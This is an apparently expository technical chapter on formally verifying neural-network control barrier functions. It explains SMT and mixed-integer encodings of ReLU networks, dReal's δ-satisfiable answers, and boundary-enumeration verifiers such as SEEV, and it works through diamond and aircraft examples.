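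One such controller applies u = 1 where x₁ ≥ x₂ and u = −1 elsewhere. On either side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂, the state moves away from it and stays in D. On the diagonal itself, the outcome depends on how a trajectory is defined. A common definition for discontinuous controllers allows any average of the nearby velocities, as if the controller were switching back and forth infinitely fast. Applying u = 1 for three eighths of the time and u = −1 for the rest gives an average input of −0.25 and a velocity of (−0.25, −0.25), which takes the state from the origin into the missing quadrant. A controller that applies u = 1 when the state reaches the origin, and then holds that input, avoids this problem.

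*Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions* (Usevitch, Garg and Panagou, 2020) uses a stricter notion that rules out such cases. Suppose each state has a set of possible velocities. A set of states is *strongly invariant* if every trajectory that starts in it and follows those velocities stays in it. If the velocity sets are convex, closed and bounded, and vary with the state in a locally Lipschitz way, strong invariance holds exactly when all the velocities at each point of the set lie in the tangent cone there. Usevitch and colleagues were concerned with safety filters because it can be hard to show that a filter's output is Lipschitz when the control input has limits.

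The remedy is to require that at every boundary state some allowed input makes b strictly increase. This margin makes it possible to select a slightly smaller set of inputs that varies in a Lipschitz way near the boundary. Any measurable choice from that set, even a discontinuous one, then keeps the state inside. The result also covers several barriers at once, including the outward-pointing corners where their sets overlap, but each barrier must have a locally Lipschitz gradient. A ReLU network's gradient jumps where its linear pieces meet, so the guarantee as stated does not apply to a neural CBF.

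## Encoding the problem for SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Because a program cannot check a barrier's two proof obligations state by state, it can instead search for a state where one of them fails, and prove the barrier by showing that no such state exists. SMT solvers and mixed-integer solvers are general-purpose programs that can do this search. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver looks for values that make a logical formula about numbers true. A mixed-integer solver minimises or maximises a quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. To use either, an engineer must write the barrier conditions in a form the solver accepts.

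### One formula for every way to fail

Take a closed-loop system dx/dt = f(x) and a safe set C where h(x) ≥ 0. The barrier fails if some state x satisfies

(b(x) ≥ 0 and h(x) < 0) or (b(x) = 0 and ∇b(x) · f(x) < 0).

The first bracket describes a violation of containment and the second a violation of invariance. A state that makes the formula true is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists, so both obligations hold everywhere.

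The three-neuron network from the first section shows both outcomes for the second bracket. Let f(x) = −x, so that the state moves straight towards the origin. In the region where all three neurons are on, b = 2 − 2x₁ and the bracket becomes

2 − 2x₁ = 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1.5 and 2x₁ < 0.

The equation gives x₁ = 1, but the last inequality requires x₁ < 0, so there is no solution. On the two slanting pieces of the boundary, db/dt equals 2, so there is no solution there either, and D is therefore invariant. If f(x) = x instead, the last inequality becomes −2x₁ < 0. The state (1, 0) then satisfies all five conditions, and the trajectory starting there leaves D.

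Ren and colleagues write the invariance formula in this way, with one bracket for each boundary region and "or" between the brackets. A verifier that has no list of regions can give the solver the network itself. Each neuron with weighted sum z and output a then contributes the condition

(z ≥ 0 and a = z) or (z ≤ 0 and a = 0),

and the solver has to work through the combinations.

The formula is harder to write when the controller can still choose its input, because a state is then a counterexample only if *every* allowed input fails there. This condition has the form "there is a state such that for all inputs", but a plain search handles only "there is". Vertovec and colleagues remove the "for all" by putting the largest db/dt that any allowed input can achieve into the formula. When each input has its own upper and lower limit, this maximum is easy to compute, because db/dt is linear in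 the input and is therefore largest when each input is at one of its limits. For the aircraft, the best turn contributes |w₃| to db/dt.

Zhang and colleagues allow any linear limits Au ≤ c and use Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when linear inequalities have no solution. In a region where b has gradient w, no allowed input keeps b from falling exactly when there are multipliers y₀ ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 with

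yᵀA = y₀ w · g and y₀ w · f + yᵀc < 0.

For the aircraft, the limits are u ≤ 1 and −u ≤ 1. With y₀ = 1, the equation becomes y₁ − y₂ = w₃, and the smallest value of y₁ + y₂ is |w₃|. The multipliers therefore exist exactly when w · f + |w₃| < 0, which is when the aircraft inequality in the first section fails. Because the statement that no input works is now a statement that some multipliers exist, the solver can search for the state and the multipliers together. Corners need a further formula of the same kind, since the diamond passes this test in every region but still fails at its vertex.

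### Z3 and polynomial systems

When f and h are polynomials, the formula consists of polynomial equations and inequalities, and the solver Z3 can decide it. Ren and colleagues identify the procedure as cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides the space into finitely many cells. No polynomial in the formula changes sign within a cell, so testing one point in each cell is enough to decide the formula. In the example with f(x) = −x, the polynomials 2 − 2x₁ and 2x₁ change sign at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0, which divides the x₁ axis into five cells: the two points and the three intervals they separate. There is no cell where 2 − 2x₁ is zero and 2x₁ is negative.

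This procedure makes verification with Z3 sound and complete, but it can be extremely slow. It solves the general problem of eliminating quantifiers over the real numbers, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Each ReLU also adds a choice between two cases.

### What dReal's answers mean

No such procedure covers sines and exponentials, so for the aircraft an engineer would use dReal, which works on boxes of states. It computes a guaranteed range for each expression over a box and discards the box if some constraint cannot hold anywhere in it. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats. If it discards every box, it returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that no state in the original box satisfies all the constraints.

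If a very small box remains, dReal returns "δ-satisfiable", where δ is an error bound that the user chooses. This means that the formula has a solution if each constraint may be violated by up to δ. The equation b = 0 becomes |b| ≤ δ, and db/dt < 0 becomes db/dt ≤ δ. A solver that always correctly returns either "unsatisfiable" or "δ-satisfiable" is *δ-complete*.

A barrier can be valid even if the solver answers δ-satisfiable. The state may lie just inside D, where b is allowed to decrease, or db/dt may be zero or slightly positive. Reducing δ helps if db/dt stays above some positive margin on the boundary, but may not help if the state moves along the boundary. For example, let b = x₂, so that D is the upper half-plane, and let the velocity be (1, 0). Then db/dt = 0 everywhere and D is invariant, but every point on the horizontal axis satisfies the weakened formula for every δ.

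Ren and colleagues therefore look for a definite counterexample first. On each boundary region they minimise w · f(x) with an ordinary optimiser, which may miss the true minimum. A negative value at a boundary point still disproves the barrier. They run dReal only when every minimum found is nonnegative. For linear systems they do not need dReal, because the minimisation is a linear program and standard methods find its true minimum.

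### Neural barriers checked with SMT solvers

Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates Using Neural Networks*, describe their work as the first to represent barrier certificates for continuous systems by neural networks. Their tool, nnbarrier, avoids corners by replacing the ReLU with a smooth curve, the "Bent ReLU":

a = 0.5z + √(0.25z² + 0.0001).

This curve is within 0.01 of max(0, z) and satisfies the polynomial equation (a − 0.5z)² = 0.25z² + 0.0001, so an exact algebraic method applies in principle. They found that this method took too much computation for a whole network, so they used it only to check piecewise-linear bounds, with two to six pieces, on the curve and its slope. The solver iSAT3, which, like dReal, works with intervals, then checked the network with these bounds in place of the curve.

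Their invariance condition is strict: with the sign convention used here, db/dt must be above zero wherever b = 0. It rejects barriers along which the state slides, but it also rules out the vanishing gradient that made b(x) = x³ pass the smooth test wrongly. Because the bounds on the curve are loose, a correct network could still fail the check. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues dealt with this by retraining each network briefly with larger safety margins until iSAT3 could prove it. All four networks in their case studies have a single hidden layer:

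| System | State variables | Neurons | Initial training (s) | iSAT3 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, with several unsafe regions | 2 | 20 | 1,731 | 635 |
| Darboux | 2 | 10 | 341 | 21 |
| With exponential and sine terms | 2 | 10 | 637 | 11 |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 10 | 3,165 | 1,003 |

With ten neurons, the check took about 50 times as long for the aircraft as for Darboux, although the two systems differ in more than the number of state variables.

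A solver's counterexamples can also improve the network. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate use them this way in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020). A learner trains a candidate on a finite set of states, and an SMT solver searches for a violation. Any violation goes into the training set, and the learner tries again. The loop ends when the solver proves that no counterexample exists or when time runs out. Any certificate the loop returns has been proved valid, but it may never return one, even if a valid barrier exists.

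In 2021, Abate and colleagues published FOSSIL, a tool that uses neural networks to synthesise barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions, which certify stability. Zhang and colleagues used its translators to pass their own ReLU networks to Z3 and dReal. On Darboux, dReal proved a barrier with 20 neurons in 0.36 seconds and one with 32 in 1.27 seconds, but did not finish within three hours on one with 64. Z3 succeeded only on a network with two layers of ten neurons, in 15.81 seconds. Because Darboux is polynomial, Z3 is complete on it and would eventually have decided the other cases too, but it was too slow to be of much use at these sizes.

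### One ReLU as four linear inequalities

A mixed-integer solver accepts linear inequalities but not the word "or". A ReLU needs "or", because it has two cases, and a variable d that must be 0 or 1 can supply it. Suppose the weighted sum z of a neuron always lies between −1 and 2. Its output a = max(0, z) is then the only value that satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ 2d and a ≤ z + 1 − d

for some allowed d. To see this, take the two values of d in turn.

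- If d = 0, the third inequality gives a ≤ 0. With a ≥ 0 this forces a = 0, and then a ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The fourth inequality, a ≤ z + 1, holds because z is at least −1.
- If d = 1, the fourth inequality gives a ≤ z. With a ≥ z this forces a = z, and then a ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0. The third inequality, a ≤ 2, holds because z is at most 2.

The variable d indicates whether the neuron is on. For z = 1.5, setting d = 0 would require both a ≤ 0 and a ≥ 1.5, so the solver has to set d = 1 and a = 1.5.

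The numbers 2 and 1 in the inequalities come from the bounds on z. For general bounds l ≤ z ≤ m with l < 0 < m, the last two inequalities are a ≤ md and a ≤ z − l(1 − d). The verifier must first compute these bounds for every neuron. A neuron whose bounds have the same sign is always on or always off and needs no d. Loose bounds keep the encoding exact but slow the solver. The solver starts by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, and this relaxation is less accurate when the bounds are wide.

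With every neuron encoded this way, the output b is a linear function of the variables. If the unsafe set is a polyhedron, containment can be checked with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that maximises b over the unsafe states. Containment holds if the maximum is below zero. A network with 32 undecided neurons has 2³² combinations of d, about 4.3 billion, but the solver does not try them all because a bound on b often rules out many at once.

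### The gradient and the dynamics

The same binary variables determine the gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, neuron j contributes its gradient, multiplied by its output weight, if dⱼ = 1 and nothing if dⱼ = 0, so ∇b is linear in the binaries. Deeper networks multiply binaries from different layers. In the three-neuron example,

∇b = −d₃ (d₁ (1, 1) + d₂ (1, −1)).

When all three neurons are on, this gives the expected (−2, 0). A solver can handle the product p = d₁d₃ exactly with the linear inequalities p ≤ d₁, p ≤ d₃, p ≥ d₁ + d₃ − 1 and p ≥ 0.

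The invariance check has to minimise ∇b · f(x) over the states with b = 0. How hard this is depends on f:

- *Constant f.* The product is linear in the binaries and their products, and the problem is still an MILP.
- *Linear f.* The product contains terms such as q = dx₁. If x₁ lies between −2 and 2, the inequalities −2d ≤ q ≤ 2d and x₁ − 2(1 − d) ≤ q ≤ x₁ + 2(1 − d) describe q exactly, so this is an MILP too.
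- *Nonlinear f.* In Darboux, the first velocity component is x₂ + 2x₁x₂, which produces terms such as dx₁x₂. A new variable s = x₁x₂ reduces each of these to a binary times s, but the equation s = x₁x₂ remains. No finite set of linear inequalities describes it exactly, even with more binaries. For the aircraft, the same problem arises with sin ψ and cos ψ.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) divide the work accordingly in *Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates*. Their tool SyntheBC turns the conditions on the network's output into MILPs and the derivative condition into a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, which allow equations such as s = x₁x₂. The optimiser Gurobi solves both and reports the best value it has found and how far that value could be from the global optimum. When Gurobi minimises db/dt, a negative value at a boundary state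 is a violation, while a guaranteed lower bound of at least zero establishes the condition. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive until the solver narrows the gap. Such solvers usually compute in floating-point arithmetic and tolerate tiny violations of the constraints, so a lower bound barely above zero may be unreliable.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested SyntheBC on eight continuous systems and three hybrid systems, which switch between modes with different dynamics. The largest system had 12 state variables. They report that SyntheBC scaled better than the earlier neural method, whose networks had 5 to 20 neurons.

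In 2022 the group extended the approach to systems whose controller is itself a neural network. In *Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks* (2022), Zhao, Chen and colleagues report that their tool, NetBC, is more effective and scalable than a method based on polynomial barriers. According to Ren and colleagues, the 2022 method encloses the possible values of the Lie derivative in a larger set and checks that set with mixed-integer programming. A check may therefore fail because the enclosure is too large, not because the barrier is invalid.

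Ren and colleagues also object that the method takes the derivative of a ReLU to be a step function, which they consider not rigorous enough to prove invariance. For example, let b(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x, and let the state move left at speed 1. Both neurons switch at the boundary point x = 0. If the step function is 0 there, the computed gradient is 0 and the check passes, even though the state leaves D. The four-inequality encoding avoids this error because it allows both d = 0 and d = 1 at z = 0. The solver can set d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0, which gives gradient 1 and db/dt = −1. This freedom occasionally causes a false alarm, since the solver may also select a region that touches the boundary only at a single point.

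More recent verifiers have tended to compute bounds instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present one, LightCROWN, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*. They describe SMT and mixed-integer methods as exact but impractical for larger networks, and suggest a hybrid in which LightCROWN certifies most of the boundary and an SMT solver handles the difficult parts. They cite the 2022 paper and a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues as examples of mixed-integer verification, but the latter's title, *Dynamic collision avoidance using velocity obstacle-based control barrier functions*, suggests a control method rather than a verifier.

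### Discrete time needs no derivative

If the system evolves in discrete time, x′ = F(x), the invariance condition is that b(F(x)) ≥ 0 at every state where b(x) ≥ 0. This condition contains no gradient, so there is no product of gradient and dynamics to encode, and corners need no special treatment. The verifier encodes the network twice, once at x and once at F(x), and searches for a state where the first output is at least zero and the second is negative. If F is affine or a ReLU network, the problem can be encoded exactly as an MILP.

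The search has to cover all of D, because a single step can take a state from well inside the set to outside it without landing on the boundary. A proof covers only the discrete time steps, but a physical aircraft moves continuously and could clip the trunk between two safe positions. Ruling this out requires a separate bound on how far the aircraft can travel in one step.

### The cost of fixing the controller

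Many of the SMT and mixed-integer methods above start from a closed-loop system. The engineer substitutes a controller k(x) for u, and the solver searches for a state where b = 0 and ∇b · (f + gk) < 0. With the controller fixed, the solver doesn't need to search for the best input or run a separate test for corners, but it can reject a valid barrier, as dReal did with the 32-neuron aircraft barrier in the first section.

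For that check, Zhang and colleagues used the steering law

u = −sin ψ + 3(x₁ sin ψ + x₂ cos ψ)/(0.5 + x₁² + x₂²),

which Zhao, Zeng and colleagues had used for the same system. At the state that dReal returned, (−0.20, 0, −0.73), this law commands a turn rate of about 1.41, which makes db/dt −1.30. Each unit of turn rate lowers db/dt by about 0.93 there, so any turn rate up to about 0.01, including every turn in the other direction, would have kept b from falling. A safety filter with α(b) = b would have cut the command from 1.41 to about 0.014, which is almost straight flight.

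The returned state is slightly off the boundary (b = 0.0033), but numerical error is still an unlikely explanation for the rejection. At a rate of −1.30, b would reach zero in about 0.0025 time units. The aircraft hardly moves in that time, so there is a true violation nearby unless the gradient changes abruptly. It is puzzling that dReal returned a result at all, because in the paper's running-time comparison it did not finish within six hours on a network of this size. The rejection presumably came from a different run.

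Zhao, Zeng and colleagues proved that their ten-neuron barrier is valid for the same steering law, so the aircraft misses the tree from every state in a given starting region. The 32-neuron barrier is not valid for this law.

A fixed controller also lengthens the formula. The steering law adds more sines and cosines and a fraction to every invariance constraint, and a neural controller adds all its neurons. Training the controller and the barrier together can reduce mismatches, as Zhao and colleagues (2020) did in a follow-up to the nnbarrier work.

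## Exact verification by enumerating the boundary regions

A trajectory moves continuously, so it can leave D only through a point where b = 0. Linear regions where b is positive throughout lie inside D, and those where it is negative throughout lie outside, so we can prove invariance by checking only the boundary regions. On each of these, b is a single affine function. There are usually few boundary regions. The aircraft barrier with 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion possible activation patterns, but in 2023 Zhang and colleagues listed only 436 at its boundary. The difficulty is finding the boundary regions without checking every possible pattern.

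Three published algorithms enumerate the boundary regions in different ways. The diamond-shaped barrier b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is small enough that each algorithm can be worked through by hand.

### The sixteen patterns of the diamond

Neurons 1 to 4 compute max(0, x₁), max(0, −x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and b is 1 minus their sum. Four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible on/off patterns, and all of them occur because a neuron whose weighted sum is exactly zero may count as on or off. Neurons 1 and 2 both have weighted sums of zero on the vertical axis, so all four ways of labelling them are allowed there.

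| Neurons on | Number of patterns | Region | Share of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1 and 2, and one of 3 and 4 | 4 | a quadrant | an edge of the diamond |
| Both or neither from one pair, and one from the other | 8 | half of an axis | a vertex |
| Both or neither from each pair | 4 | the origin | none |

The patterns in the last two rows are *degenerate*, meaning that their regions have no interior. For example, the pattern in which neurons 1, 2 and 3 are on requires x₁ ≥ 0 and −x₁ ≥ 0, so its region is the upper half of the vertical axis. Trained networks rarely contain two neurons that mirror each other exactly, but networks written by hand often do, and a verifier should handle both kinds of network.

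### From a grid of cells to a list of regions

The 2023 algorithm of Zhang and colleagues first divides the state space into equal cells. For the diamond, we can divide the square from −2 to 2 in each coordinate into 25 cells with sides of 0.8. The algorithm computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on b over each cell by enclosing every ReLU between straight lines. It keeps a cell if the two bounds have opposite signs or one of them is zero. Here it keeps the eight cells surrounding the central one. In the central cell, both coordinates lie between −0.4 and 0.4, so b is at least 0.2 and the boundary cannot pass through.

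For each remaining cell, the program then computes the range of every neuron's weighted sum with interval arithmetic, a coarser method that tracks only the lowest and highest values through the network. A neuron is undecided if its range includes both negative and positive values, and the program lists every on/off combination of the undecided neurons. In the cell just above the centre, x₁ runs from −0.4 to 0.4 and x₂ from 0.4 to 1.2. Neurons 1 and 2 are undecided, neuron 3 is on and neuron 4 is off, which leaves four candidate patterns. In the four diagonal cells every neuron is decided, so each cell has only one candidate.

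Some candidates may be impossible, because interval arithmetic treats the neurons as independent. The program therefore solves a linear program for each candidate to find a state in the cell that satisfies all the pattern's neuron inequalities and makes its affine formula for b equal to zero. If there is no such state, it drops the candidate. On the diamond this step removes nothing, and twelve patterns remain, four for the quadrants and eight for the half-axes.

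If the program had also used interval arithmetic for b, there would have been more candidates to prune. Each neuron's output in the central cell lies between 0 and 0.4, so the interval bounds on b are −0.6 and 1, and the program would have kept the cell. All four neurons are undecided there, which gives sixteen candidates, and the linear programs would have rejected all of them.

To handle corners, the program also lists groups of regions that share a boundary point. Four of the twelve patterns have regions that contain the top vertex (0, 1), which gives 11 groups of two or more. The exact condition applies only to the group of all four, because a state at the vertex may move into any of those regions.

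The last step is to solve one set of optimisation problems for each region and each group. To check containment, the program minimises h over the part of the boundary in that region, and a negative minimum is a violation. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels "safe" and "unsafe" here.) The invariance check is harder because of the control input.

### Turning "no input works" into a search for multipliers

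The previous section gave Zhang and colleagues' condition, derived from Farkas' lemma, for a state where no allowed input works. The diamond shows where the condition's multipliers come from.

Suppose for now that u must lie between −1 and 1. At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) of the upper right edge, the velocity is (0.5 + u, 2), so db/dt = −2.5 − u. Keeping b from falling requires u ≤ −2.5, but the lower limit on u requires −u ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1.5, which is false, so no input satisfies both.

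Farkas' lemma states that such a contradiction exists whenever a finite list of linear inequalities in u has no solution. One can multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number and add the results so that u cancels, leaving the false statement that zero is at most some negative number. The verifier can therefore search for a state together with its multipliers. In this example both multipliers are 1.

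A corner is a counterexample only if every region that meets there fails, so the solver has to find a separate set of multipliers for each region, all at the same state. With no limit on u, the top vertex of the diamond gives:

| Neurons on | To stay in the region | To keep b from falling | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | −u ≤ 0 | u ≤ −5 | the sum gives 0 ≤ −5 |
| 2, 3 | u ≤ 0 | −u ≤ −5 | the sum gives 0 ≤ −5 |
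| 1, 2, 3 | u = 0 | 0 ≤ −5 | the last inequality alone |
| 3 | u = 0 | 0 ≤ −5 | the last inequality alone |

All four regions have multipliers, so (0, 1) is a counterexample.

The paper writes this search as a minimisation in which the solver varies the state and the multipliers to make the largest of the regions' totals as low as possible. A negative result means that the barrier is unsafe. However, multiplying all the multipliers by ten turns 0 ≤ −5 into 0 ≤ −50, so the minimum is minus infinity if any counterexample exists. If none exists, the minimum is zero, which the solver reaches by setting every multiplier to zero. Requiring each region's multipliers to add up to 1 would prevent this scaling and rule out the all-zero solution.

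The problem is also nonlinear because the unknown multipliers are multiplied by functions of the unknown state. If g is constant and f is linear, the only nonlinear terms are products of two unknowns. Replacing f with guaranteed bounds turns the problem into a linear program, which is easier to solve but no longer exact.

Some regions need no search. If the input is unlimited, g is constant and the input affects b in a region, then a large enough input keeps b from falling anywhere in that region's interior. All four quadrants of the diamond pass this way, so the program finds the barrier's fault only when it checks the vertices.

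### Spreading along the boundary one neuron at a time

Interval bounds become looser with every layer, so in a deep network the grid method produces many candidate regions that do not exist. The SEEV verifier, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2024, finds one boundary region and then follows the boundary from region to region, so it needs neither the grid nor the interval bounds.

To find the first region, the program takes an unsafe sample where b is negative and a safe sample where b is positive. Since b is continuous, it must be zero somewhere on the line segment between them. The program takes the midpoint and solves a linear program to check whether the region containing it meets b = 0. If not, it keeps the half of the segment on which b changes sign and repeats the check at the new midpoint. For the diamond, whose safe set is the disc of radius 3, let the unsafe sample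 be (3, 1) and the safe one (0.2, 0.2). The midpoint is (1.6, 0.6), where neurons 1 and 3 are on. This point is well outside the diamond, but its quadrant contains an edge, so the search ends at the first check.

For each region it has found, the algorithm tests the neurons one at a time. It solves a linear program to find a point in the region where both b and the neuron's weighted sum are zero. If such a point exists, the algorithm flips the neuron's on/off state and adds the new activation pattern to a queue. When it later takes that pattern from the queue, it solves another linear program to confirm that the pattern's region meets b = 0.

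On the diamond, the first round of flips looks like a failure. Starting from the pattern with neurons 1 and 3 on:

- neuron 1 reaches zero at (0, 1), and turning it off leaves only neuron 3 on;
- neuron 2 is also at zero there, and turning it on gives the pattern 1, 2, 3;
- neurons 3 and 4 reach zero at (1, 0), and flipping them gives the patterns 1 and 1, 3, 4.

All four new patterns are degenerate. The neighbouring quadrant on the left has neurons 2 and 3 on, so reaching it takes two flips. In the next round, the program reaches it by turning on neuron 2 from the pattern with only neuron 3 on. Over five rounds it finds 1, 4, 2, 4 and 1 patterns, the same twelve that the grid method finds. A program that discarded flat regions immediately would stop after the first quadrant and find only a quarter of the boundary.

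If the boundary is connected, single flips are enough for the search to reach all of it, even where several neurons switch at once, provided that the program keeps the degenerate patterns. A neuron at its switching point outputs zero whether we label it on or off, so relabelling it changes neither b nor the weighted sums of later neurons at that point. A point where k neurons switch therefore belongs to the regions of all 2ᵏ patterns, and single flips connect any two of them.

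SEEV next builds the groups of regions for the corners, which it calls hinges. It starts with pairs of patterns that differ in one neuron and adds one region at a time, up to a maximum group size given as an input. Four patterns meet at the top of the diamond, so a maximum of three would leave out the one group that the exact condition concerns.

SEEV then runs its checks in order of increasing computation, starting with containment. Containment is easy to check for the aircraft because h(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.04 is convex, and standard methods can find the true minimum of a convex function over a polyhedron. When each input has its own limits, SEEV can check invariance inside a region without multipliers, because the best value of each input is at one of its limits and the solver has to search only over states. If f and g are linear in the state, this check too is a linear program.

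At a corner, SEEV first tries two quick tests:

- If the drift alone raises b in every region that meets there, an input of zero is safe.
- If the input is unlimited and one of its components pushes b in the same direction in every region, a large enough value of that component is safe.

The trained network described earlier passes the second test at its corner (−0.19, 2.91), where all four rates are negative. The top of the diamond fails both tests. SEEV solves the full problem for a corner only after such a failure, and here it returns (0, 1) as a counterexample. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark runs, the two faster tests were enough for most regions.

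### Crossing facets and discarding flat regions

Ren and colleagues verify closed-loop systems, in which the controller is fixed. They prove that only regions containing a full piece of the boundary matter in this case, so their program can ignore the corner groups and discard the flat patterns. The program must still be able to recognise the flat patterns and continue the enumeration past them.

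The search starts much like SEEV's, with a line segment between a point where b is negative and one where it is positive. Here the program keeps halving the segment until it is shorter than a chosen length. It draws a box around the remaining segment, uses interval bounds to find which neurons could be either active or inactive in the box, and lists the possible activation patterns, which are usually few because the box is small. The program then takes the first pattern that passes a dimension test.

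The test computes the dimension of the set of states that lie in the region and satisfy b = 0. For each linear inequality that describes this set, the program finds the minimum and maximum of its left-hand side over the set. If the two are equal, the inequality holds as an equation on the set. The dimension is the number of state variables minus the number of independent equations, so a full piece of the boundary has exactly one independent equation, b = 0.

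In the diamond's quadrant where neurons 1 and 3 are on, x₁ and x₂ both vary between 0 and 1 along the edge. The only equation is x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1 and the region passes. When only neuron 3 is on, the inequalities force x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. These are two independent equations, so the dimension is 2 − 2 = 0 and the region fails.

To move from one region to the next, the program searches each of the region's facets (its flat sides) for a point that is also on the boundary of D. It then lists every pattern that contains this point and applies the dimension test to each. On the facet x₁ = 0 of the upper right quadrant, the program finds the point (0, 1), which has four patterns. The upper left quadrant passes the test and the two flat patterns fail, so the program has changed two neurons in one step. The facet x₂ = 0 leads to the lower right quadrant in the same way, and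 one more step completes the list. The list contains four regions, while the other two algorithms list twelve.

This method can check the diamond's system only once a controller is fixed. With u = −3x₁, which pulls the state towards the vertical axis, db/dt on the upper right edge is 3x₁ − 5x₂. Since this is linear, a linear program finds its exact minimum, −5 at the vertex (0, 1). On this edge, b decreases wherever x₁ is below 0.625, so the barrier fails for this controller. The multipliers at the vertex already showed that every other controller fails too.

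With nonlinear dynamics, the program tries an ordinary optimiser first and then dReal, as in the previous section. This procedure settled all 24 networks in Ren and colleagues' experiments, disproving seven and proving that the other 17 keep their certified sets invariant. These 17 sets also contain the required starting states and exclude the unsafe ones.

### What "exact" leaves open

The conditions behind these algorithms are necessary and sufficient under the assumptions about D and the controller in the section on corners, but in several places the programs do not fully check them.

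The most serious gap is in the nonlinear programs. An ordinary optimiser moves downhill from a starting point and stops at the nearest low point, which may not be the lowest. Let s measure position along one piece of the boundary, with db/dt = s⁴ − 2s² + 0.3s + 0.8. An optimiser that starts at s = 1 stops near s = 0.96, where db/dt is 0.09, and misses the violation at s = −1, where db/dt is −0.5. Ren and colleagues raise this objection to the 2023 method, which is unsound unless the solver finds the true minimum every time.

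The objection does not apply where the problem reduces to a linear program, or to some nonlinear systems. In the six-dimensional system Decay, one of the four that Ren and colleagues used, the velocity is −x(1 + ‖x‖²). On a region where b = w · x + r, every boundary state has w · x = −r, so db/dt = r(1 + ‖x‖²). This has the same sign as the constant r at every boundary state in the region, so the optimiser cannot return the wrong sign.

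The SEEV paper avoids the problem by guaranteeing only that a barrier is valid if it passes with dReal as the solver. The guarantee doesn't cover barriers that fail, because a "δ-satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm. Ren and colleagues count such a result as inconclusive. When dReal does the final check, neither method is complete for systems with sines or exponentials, although the conditions being checked are exact.

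#### Boundaries in several pieces

Both methods that follow the boundary can miss part of it. Let D be a ring between two diamonds, the set where |x₁| + |x₂| is between 0.5 and 2, with an unsafe disc of radius 0.2 at the centre. A ReLU network can represent this set. Suppose each state x moves directly outwards with velocity x. A search that starts on a line from the centre to a point in the ring finds the inner edges but not the outer ones, because no chain of boundary regions connects them. On the inner edges b rises at rate 0.5, so the program accepts the barrier, even though every trajectory that starts in D leaves it through the outer edges.

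The trajectories in this example are still safe, because they would have to cross the inner edge to reach the disc, and the proof rules that out. SEEV, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on this. It checks the connected piece of the boundary that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and repeats the search if either set has several parts. But the program has not shown that D is invariant, and a safety filter could have no permitted input at the outer edge.

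Ren and colleagues prove that their search finds every boundary region if the whole boundary is connected. Their further remark that it finds the complete boundary of one connected part of D is false for the ring, which is connected but has a boundary in two separate pieces. The grid method avoids this problem because it examines every cell.

#### Containment away from the boundary

Checking containment only on the boundary can also miss unsafe states inside D. Suppose the aircraft's D consists of all positions within distance 1 of the trunk's centre. Every state on the boundary of D is safe, but the whole trunk lies inside D. The 2023 check covers only boundary states, so it would find no violation of containment.

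Ren and colleagues close this gap with one extra test. If the unsafe set is connected and does not touch the boundary of D, it lies either entirely inside D or entirely outside, so the program only has to check that b is negative at one unsafe state. SEEV has already made this check, because its first line starts at an unsafe state where b is negative.

#### A flat region that passes the dimension test

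The test of Ren and colleagues measures a region's share of the boundary but not the region itself. A flat region that lies wholly in the boundary therefore passes. The paper notes this case and considers it harmless, but it can lead to a false disproof. Consider

b(x) = 3x₂ − 2 max(0, x₂) + 2 max(0, −x₂),

where the term 3x₂ comes from a further neuron that is always on in the state space. This is a roundabout way of writing b = x₂. On the horizontal axis, both of the other neurons are at zero and may count as on. The formula for that pattern is 3x₂ − 2x₂ − 2x₂ = −x₂, which has the wrong sign. If the state moves straight up, D is invariant, but this pattern gives db/dt = −1 and the program would declare the barrier invalid. Checking that the region has an interior, which the paper's own definition requires, removes the error. A trained network is unlikely to contain such a pair of neurons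 in the first place.

### Which verifier first disproved a barrier?

Ren and colleagues say their method is the first, to their knowledge, that can prove a ReLU barrier certificate invalid. They argue that a failed check in the 2023 method is inconclusive, because that method can raise false alarms at the edges of regions.

The argument does not hold for containment, because a state with b = 0 and h < 0 invalidates the barrier regardless of which region the state belongs to. The 2023 method found such violations in two half-trained networks.

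SEEV returned counterexamples for invariance a year before the claim. It outputs either "true" or "false" with a state that violates one of the conditions. The flowchart on a conference poster by Zhang and colleagues shows that a barrier that fails an invariance test that takes little computation goes on to the exact test, and SEEV returns a counterexample if the barrier fails that test too. SEEV also adds these states to the training data. Across eight combinations of system and network size, with three training runs each, 12 of 24 runs produced a barrier that passed verification within 50 passes through the data, compared with one of 24 without the counterexamples.

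Some of SEEV's counterexamples may be false, although a state can improve training without disproving the barrier. For example, the barrier b(x) = x₂ + max(0, x₂ − |x₁|) from the section on corners is valid when the state moves to the right, but SEEV would return the origin as a counterexample if the solver treats regions as closed. dReal's error margin could also produce false counterexamples.

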